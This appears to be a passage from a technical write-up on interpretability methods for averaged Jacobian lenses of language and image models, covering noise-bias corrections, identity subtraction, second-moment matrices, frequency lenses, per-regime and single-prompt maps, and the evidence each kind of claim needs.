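A report should give context coherence and evenness alongside the retained share, because different gain patterns can produce the same retained share. A path with gain 3 in a tenth of contexts and 0 in the rest has a retained share of 0.1, with a coherence of 1 and an evenness of 0.1. A path with gain $+2$ in 66% of contexts and $-2$ in 34% also has a retained share of 0.1, but its coherence is 0.32 and its evenness is 1.

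For the full distribution, it helps to split each response into its component along the mean response and the size of what remains:

$$s_c = \langle J_c v, \hat{u} \rangle, \qquad r_c = \sqrt{\|J_c v\|^2 - s_c^2}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the unit vector along $\bar{J}v$, computed from the fitting prompts, not the new ones. If the values of $s_c$ form peaks on both sides of zero, some contexts reverse the effect. A spike at zero with a long tail suggests a path that is active in few contexts. Large values of $r_c$ mean that the change also has large components in other directions. When the mean response is close to zero, $\hat{u}$ is mostly noise, and cosine similarities between pairs of contexts are more useful.

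Statisticians had already met this problem with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input. The plot is flat if the input raises the prediction in half the cases and lowers it equally in the other half. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate curve for each case, so the two groups appear as crossing lines.

For a language model, each curve would show one token's score in one context as the activation moves by an amount $\alpha$ along $v$. The slope at $\alpha = 0$ is the local derivative, and the rest of the curve shows how far a straight-line prediction holds. With nine values of $\alpha$ and 80 contexts, the plot takes 720 forward passes. It covers only one direction and one token, so it is better for checking a specific claim than for surveying the whole map.

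### Removing noise bias

The upward bias in the squared length of a sample mean comes from each context's product with itself. Leaving those products out removes it:

$$\|\bar{J}v\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \langle J_c v,\, J_{c'} v \rangle$$

There is no need to compute all the pairs. If $R_{\text{raw}}$ is the retained share computed in the ordinary way from $N$ contexts, the corrected value is

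$$R = \frac{N R_{\text{raw}} - 1}{N - 1}$$

For example, a raw share of 0.16 from 10 contexts becomes 0.07 after correction. When the true share is zero, the corrected value is often slightly negative. Researchers should keep the negative values when they average over directions, because replacing them with zeros brings the bias back.

The contexts in each pair have to come from different prompts, because positions in the same passage are not independent.

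Anyone who has fitted the lens on two separate halves of the prompts can estimate the retained share without storing any local Jacobians. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the two maps, each the mean over $n$ prompts, and let $V$ be the mean squared distance of a single prompt's Jacobian from the true mean. The noise in the two halves is independent, so

$$\|\bar{J}\|_F^2 \approx \langle J_A, J_B \rangle_F, \qquad V \approx \frac{n}{2}\,\|J_A - J_B\|_F^2$$

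and the retained share for the whole matrix is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. Suppose each half has 500 prompts and the two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In units where $\|\bar{J}\|_F^2 = 1$, the squared difference between them is about 0.02, which makes $V$ about 5 and the retained share about one sixth. The two lenses look almost identical, yet the mean accounts for only a sixth of the squared size of the Jacobians it came from.

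This estimate treats each prompt's mean over positions as one response. Differences between positions within a prompt have already cancelled in that mean, so the share for a single pair of positions can be much lower.

*Anthropic's J Lens* used the difference between two halves to measure noise in GPT-2 medium. The relative error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as expected for independent prompts, and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. The scatter relative to the squared size of the mean was therefore about 16 times as large at layer 4. If the retained share were 0.5 at layer 20, it would be about 0.06 at layer 4. These two shares are only an illustration, because the post reports the ratio of the errors and not the shares themselves. Early layers evidently need far more prompts for the same precision.

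In general, the relative error of a mean over $N$ independent contexts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - R}{R\,N}}$$

With 1,000 contexts, the relative sampling error is 3% for a retained share of 0.5 and 31% for a share of 0.01. Mackey and colleagues had this problem when they restricted their Jacobians to directions in which activations vary. The restricted maps varied more, so they doubled the fitting set to 2,000 passages. In Qwen, the readouts were still improving noticeably as they added text.

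### Refitting on a different mix of text

Comparing maps fitted on two halves of the same corpus can reveal sampling noise, but not whether the map depends on the choice of corpus. Ostrow and colleagues fitted the lens on one dataset, for one source layer and one range of lags, and they list as a limitation that the effect of changing these choices is unclear. They tested the resulting directions on other kinds of text, but a stricter check would refit the map itself on that text.

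Fitting a separate map for each kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles, code, dialogue and Chinese web pages, takes the least compute. The averaged Jacobian for any mixture is then a weighted sum of these maps, with no further derivatives to compute. A reader who cares about code can see how the map changes when code makes up half the corpus instead of a tenth.

Noise also inflates the distance between two such maps. If researchers fit each map twice, on halves $A$ and $B$, the product

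$$\langle A_1 - A_2,\; B_1 - B_2 \rangle_F$$

estimates the true squared distance between the means for text types 1 and 2 without that bias. Dividing by the squared size of the overall mean gives a figure that readers can interpret.

Other fitting choices are worth checking in the same way, because some affect the result more than the sample does. In *J Lens*, the GPT-2 replication described earlier, one such choice was leaving out the first positions of each passage. *JLD*, the image study, compared a lens aimed at the model's final output with one aimed at the next block. The subspaces selected with the two lenses overlapped by only 0.510, far less than those from different sets of images.

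### Subtracting the identity

For a source and target at the same position, we can separate the direct route's identity matrix from the rest:

$$J_c = I + D_c$$

where $D_c$ comes from the layers in between. The identity is the same in every context, so it raises every measure of agreement.

Suppose the layers' responses $D_c v$ to a unit vector $v$ average to zero and have a mean squared size of 1. The full responses $v + D_c v$ then average to $v$, which has squared size 1, and their mean squared size is $1 + 1 = 2$. The retained share is 50%, even though the mean contains none of the layers' contribution. If the layers' responses are half as large, with a mean squared size of 0.25, the share rises to 80%.

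The remedy is to compute the same measures for $D_c$. How much to subtract depends on how the map combines positions:

- The original lens procedure sums over target positions, so each source position's total contains exactly one identity matrix.
- A uniform mean over $H + 1$ lags that includes lag 0 contains $I/(H+1)$.
- Jacobians at lags of 1 or more contain no identity, so the coherence measurements by Ostrow and colleagues need no correction.

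The target also has to be the residual stream before the final normalisation, because the normalisation would change the identity by a different amount in each context.

Subtracting the identity from $J_c$ to get $D_c$ can raise or lower the retained share. Suppose the layers always remove 90% of a change along $v$ and also add a context-specific response that averages to zero and has a mean squared size of 0.09. The retained share is then $0.81/0.90 = 0.9$ for $D_c$ but only $0.01/0.10 = 0.1$ for $J_c$. Both shares belong in the report, because the layers' contribution can be mostly the same across contexts even when the total response mostly varies.

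*Anthropic's J Lens* added a multiple of the identity to the averaged Jacobian of GPT-2 medium. The averaged map's strongest directions had about ten times the gain of the direct route, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over content. Adding the identity improved next-token readouts at every layer. At layer 12 the score reached 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens, although some of the post's results rest on only 32 samples. Adding the identity can be a sensible repair for a readout, but it pulls the lens towards the logit lens, and the new matrix is no longer the mean effect over any set of contexts.

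### Keeping the size of cancelled responses

Opposite responses cancel because the averaging takes place before anyone measures their size. Squaring first avoids this:

$$M = \mathbb{E}[J_c^{\top} J_c], \qquad v^{\top} M v = \mathbb{E}\|J_c v\|^2$$

A path with gain $+2$ in half the contexts and $-2$ in the other half contributes 0 to $\bar{J}$ and 4 to $M$. The quantity $v^{\top}Mv$ is also the denominator of the retained share $R(v)$, so anyone who has both matrices can compute $R(v)$ for any direction $v$ without running the model again.

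The difference $M - \bar{J}^{\top}\bar{J}$ measures how much squared response the mean leaves out in each direction, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions where the mean leaves out the most. Ostrow and colleagues suggest finding context-dependent information by looking for directions with the lowest context coherence. Because coherence is a ratio, this could easily select directions that hardly affect the output. The leading eigenvectors avoid this problem because they depend on the size of the missing response.

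Estimating $M$ takes little compute because it doesn't require a full Jacobian. One backward pass from a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers at the output gives $g = J_c^{\top} z$. The average of $g g^{\top}$ over many draws of $z$ is $J_c^{\top} J_c$, because the average of $z z^{\top}$ is the identity.

In October 2026 *JLD* used this matrix to measure how different two pictures look to people. The image model DINOv2-S describes each small patch of a picture with 384 numbers, and $M$ showed which changes to an early patch description affect the model's final output most. The fit used four crops from each of 100 unlabelled images and eight random vectors per crop, which required 3,200 backward passes and took 35 seconds on one A100 GPU. Exact Jacobians for the same crops would have needed 48 times as many passes.

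The 64 leading directions accounted for 76.5% of the total squared response. The distance between two pictures is the size of the difference between their early patch descriptions along those 64 directions. On one standard set of distorted pictures, this distance had a correlation of 0.850 with human ratings, compared with 0.784 when all 384 directions counted equally. In another test, with 153 small distortions, the size of the change along the 64 directions had a correlation of 0.643 with the change in the model's output, compared with 0.147 for the size of the full change.

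A second-moment summary can therefore select directions that matter for individual pictures. The study compared these directions with random ones, with principal components and with the unfiltered features, but not with directions from a plain averaged Jacobian, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding cancellation.

$M$ loses the output directions. Rotating a context's output leaves $J_c^{\top}J_c$ unchanged, so $M$ can't be used to rank tokens. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[J_c J_c^{\top}]$ keeps the output directions but loses the input ones. Squaring also gives more weight to contexts with large Jacobians. For example, a path with gain 100 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest has a mean gain of 1 but a mean squared gain of 100. A report should therefore show whether $M$ changes much when the few largest Jacobians are left out.

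### Lenses for responses that alternate or rotate

The correction that Ostrow and colleagues propose for rotating responses gives a family of lenses, one for each frequency $\omega$:

$$\bar{J}^{\,\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\, \frac{1}{H} \sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau} K(c, \tau)$$

At $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary average over lags 1 to $H$. At $\omega = \pi$ the factor alternates between $-1$ and $+1$, so responses that reverse at every token add up instead of cancelling. The frequencies run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ because a rotation of more than half a turn per token looks the same as a smaller rotation in the other direction.

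For the alternating state in the earlier ring task, the lens for $\omega = \pi$ changes the sum of the responses from $-0.38$ to the full 1.59. However, it wouldn't recover the path lost in the two-direction example, because averaging over contexts still cancels that path.

Each extra frequency takes about two more fits. The standard procedure starts its backward passes from all target positions at once. To get another frequency $\omega$, one weights target position $t'$ by $\cos \omega t'$ in one fit and $\sin \omega t'$ in another, then corrects the phase at each source position. For $\omega = \pi$, a single fit is enough. For a few directions, forward passes are simpler because they return every lag separately.

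Such a lens outputs a vector of complex numbers, which doesn't translate into one ranked list of tokens. The magnitudes show how strongly each token's score oscillates, and the phases show when the score peaks. So far, Ostrow and colleagues have tested these lenses only in the toy task, and their plotted results come from a single training run. They suggest that high frequencies could isolate syntax, which changes from word to word. But real sentences don't alternate on a fixed schedule, so a syntactic signal might be spread over many frequencies.

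### Reporting frequency and gain separately

When a path is open only in some contexts, it is more useful to report how often it is open and how strong it is when open than to report its mean gain. For example, "gain 3 in 10% of contexts" would replace "mean gain 0.3".

Most gates close gradually, so the first number depends on the chosen threshold. A curve showing the fraction of contexts in which the response exceeds each size requires no single threshold. The area under the curve equals the mean size of the responses, and the curve's shape shows whether that mean comes from many weak responses or a few strong ones.

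Estimating these numbers requires a reasonably large sample. If a path is open in 8 of 80 new contexts, its true frequency could plausibly be from about 5% to 19%. If it is open in none of them, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is 3.7%. A path open in 1% of contexts would be missing from 45% of samples of this size. To make a claim about rare paths, researchers should add contexts in which the path ought to be open, and report those separately so they don't distort the estimated frequency.

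A path's frequency and gain don't show what activates it. A list of the texts with the strongest responses can suggest a hypothesis to test on a new sample. Filtering position pairs by Jacobian energy, as Yan and colleagues did, also restores some of a rare path's strength, but it combines frequency and gain in one matrix again.

### One map per regime

If contexts fall into regimes, the natural summary is a separate mean for each. Researchers can group contexts by a visible feature of the text, such as its language, or by clustering the local responses. They then have to test the means on contexts they didn't use to form the groups, especially if they used clustering, because adding maps always improves the fit to the contexts they did use.

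The test compares two errors on the new contexts. One is the mean squared distance between $J_c v$ and the prediction of the single map. The other uses the map for the context's own regime. Separate maps reduce the error by the spread between regimes, but each comes from fewer contexts and so contains more noise. For $K$ equal groups and $N$ fitting contexts in total, separate maps do better roughly when

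$$\text{spread between regimes} > \frac{K-1}{N} \times \text{spread within regimes}$$

With eight groups and 100 contexts, the spread between regimes must be at least 7% of the spread within them for separate group maps to do better than the single map. With 1,000 contexts, 0.7% is enough. A measurable improvement can therefore be too small to matter, so a report should give its size as well as whether there was one. Groups assigned at random are a useful baseline because they should do slightly worse than the single map.

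Using a separate map for each regime also requires knowing which regime a new context belongs to before computing its Jacobian. If two equally common regimes have means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the single map lies halfway between them and adds $\Delta^2/4$ to the squared error in every context. Choosing the wrong regime's map adds $\Delta^2$, and choosing the right one adds nothing. The single map therefore has lower average squared error if the choice is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

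The English and Chinese lenses of He and colleagues are maps of this kind, but they were compared on the tokens they showed, not on how well they predicted local responses. Fitting a map per regime takes little extra work if the prompts for the averaged map can be reused, though rare regimes need additional text. These maps lose everything that varies within a regime. For a smooth family of contexts, such as the rotations spread evenly between $-60$ and $+60$ degrees, any division into groups is arbitrary.

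### Maps for a single prompt

No average is needed to describe one prompt, because the Jacobian at that prompt gives the exact response to a small change. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses such derivatives to measure which tokens in a prompt influence the model's prediction. Its three variants measure influence on the scores of particular tokens, on the whole predicted distribution and on the model's confidence.

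For one output score, a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to the activation at every position. The full matrix needs one pass per output coordinate, about as much compute as adding one more prompt to a lens fit. The result holds only for that prompt and for small changes. It can also be worse for reading concepts, as the comparison by Mackey and colleagues showed.

Golden's map with frozen gates reproduces the model's whole output instead of its response to a change. A single SiLU neuron, $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, shows the difference. At $x = 2$, its gate $\sigma(x)$ equals 0.881.

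| At $x = 2$ | Frozen gate | Ordinary derivative | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.881 | 1.091 | – |
| Slope times 2, as an estimate of $f(2)$ | 1.762 | 2.182 | 1.762 |
| Slope times 0.1, as an estimate of the change when $x$ rises to 2.1 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The frozen map gives the exact output but the wrong change in output, because it leaves out the slight opening of the switch as $x$ rises. The derivative includes that effect, so it gives the right change, but it does not reproduce the output itself.

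For a whole model, Golden obtains one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the output vector. The relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in single precision. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in double precision, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output in this way.

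A frozen map also avoids a problem with local readouts, which arises because the derivative omits the activation's own contribution to a normalised block. In the earlier one-block model $f(h) = h + Mh/\|h\|$, freezing $\|h\|$ at its value for a given $h$ gives a map that returns the full output $f(h)$ when applied to that $h$.

More than one map can be exact at the same input. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6. Freezing the 3 gives an exact map that attributes the entire output to the second factor, and freezing the 2 gives another exact map that attributes it to the first. Golden freezes the SiLU factor and the attention weights, so the map attributes nothing to a word that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere. An ordinary derivative would include that effect.

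Even a nearby input needs a new set of frozen matrices, which requires computing a full Jacobian each time. Averaging these matrices over prompts would bring back cancellation, shrinkage and mixture effects, because the frozen gates differ between prompts.

### What each claim requires

A concept readout doesn't require an accurate Jacobian, but it needs its own controls. The thresholded lens in *J Lens* that showed only filler tokens drew its weights from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, whose activations are always very large. Applying the lens to activations from unrelated prompts would expose such a failure, because the ranked list would hardly change. The settings should also be chosen on different prompts from those used to report the results. Mackey and colleagues tuned their method on the first 30 items of the evaluation and reported scores only for the rest.

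Passing these controls doesn't guarantee that a readout is correct, because an averaged map also depends on how the network would respond to activations it doesn't produce in practice.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A small change has this average effect over a stated corpus | $\bar{J}v$, with the lags and position weights, and an error estimate from two halves of the prompts | A map fitted on a different corpus |
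| A change has this effect in one prompt | $J_c v$ for that prompt, or the actual intervention if the change is large | A large mean response, or a high retained share over other prompts |
| There is no path from this direction to the output | Small squared responses in contexts likely to open the path, with an upper limit on how often it could be open | A mean response close to zero |
| The model reads a direction consistently | High context coherence and evenness on new contexts of several kinds, corrected for noise and for the identity | A place among the lens's leading directions |
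| The transport between two layers has this spectrum | Singular values of many local Jacobians, computed one by one and then summarised | Singular values or eigenvalues of the mean, or of a product of means |
| An activation represents a concept | A high rank on new prompts that require the concept and a low rank on similar prompts that don't, stable across refits; for a causal claim, an edit that changes the answer | A plausible list of tokens from one prompt |
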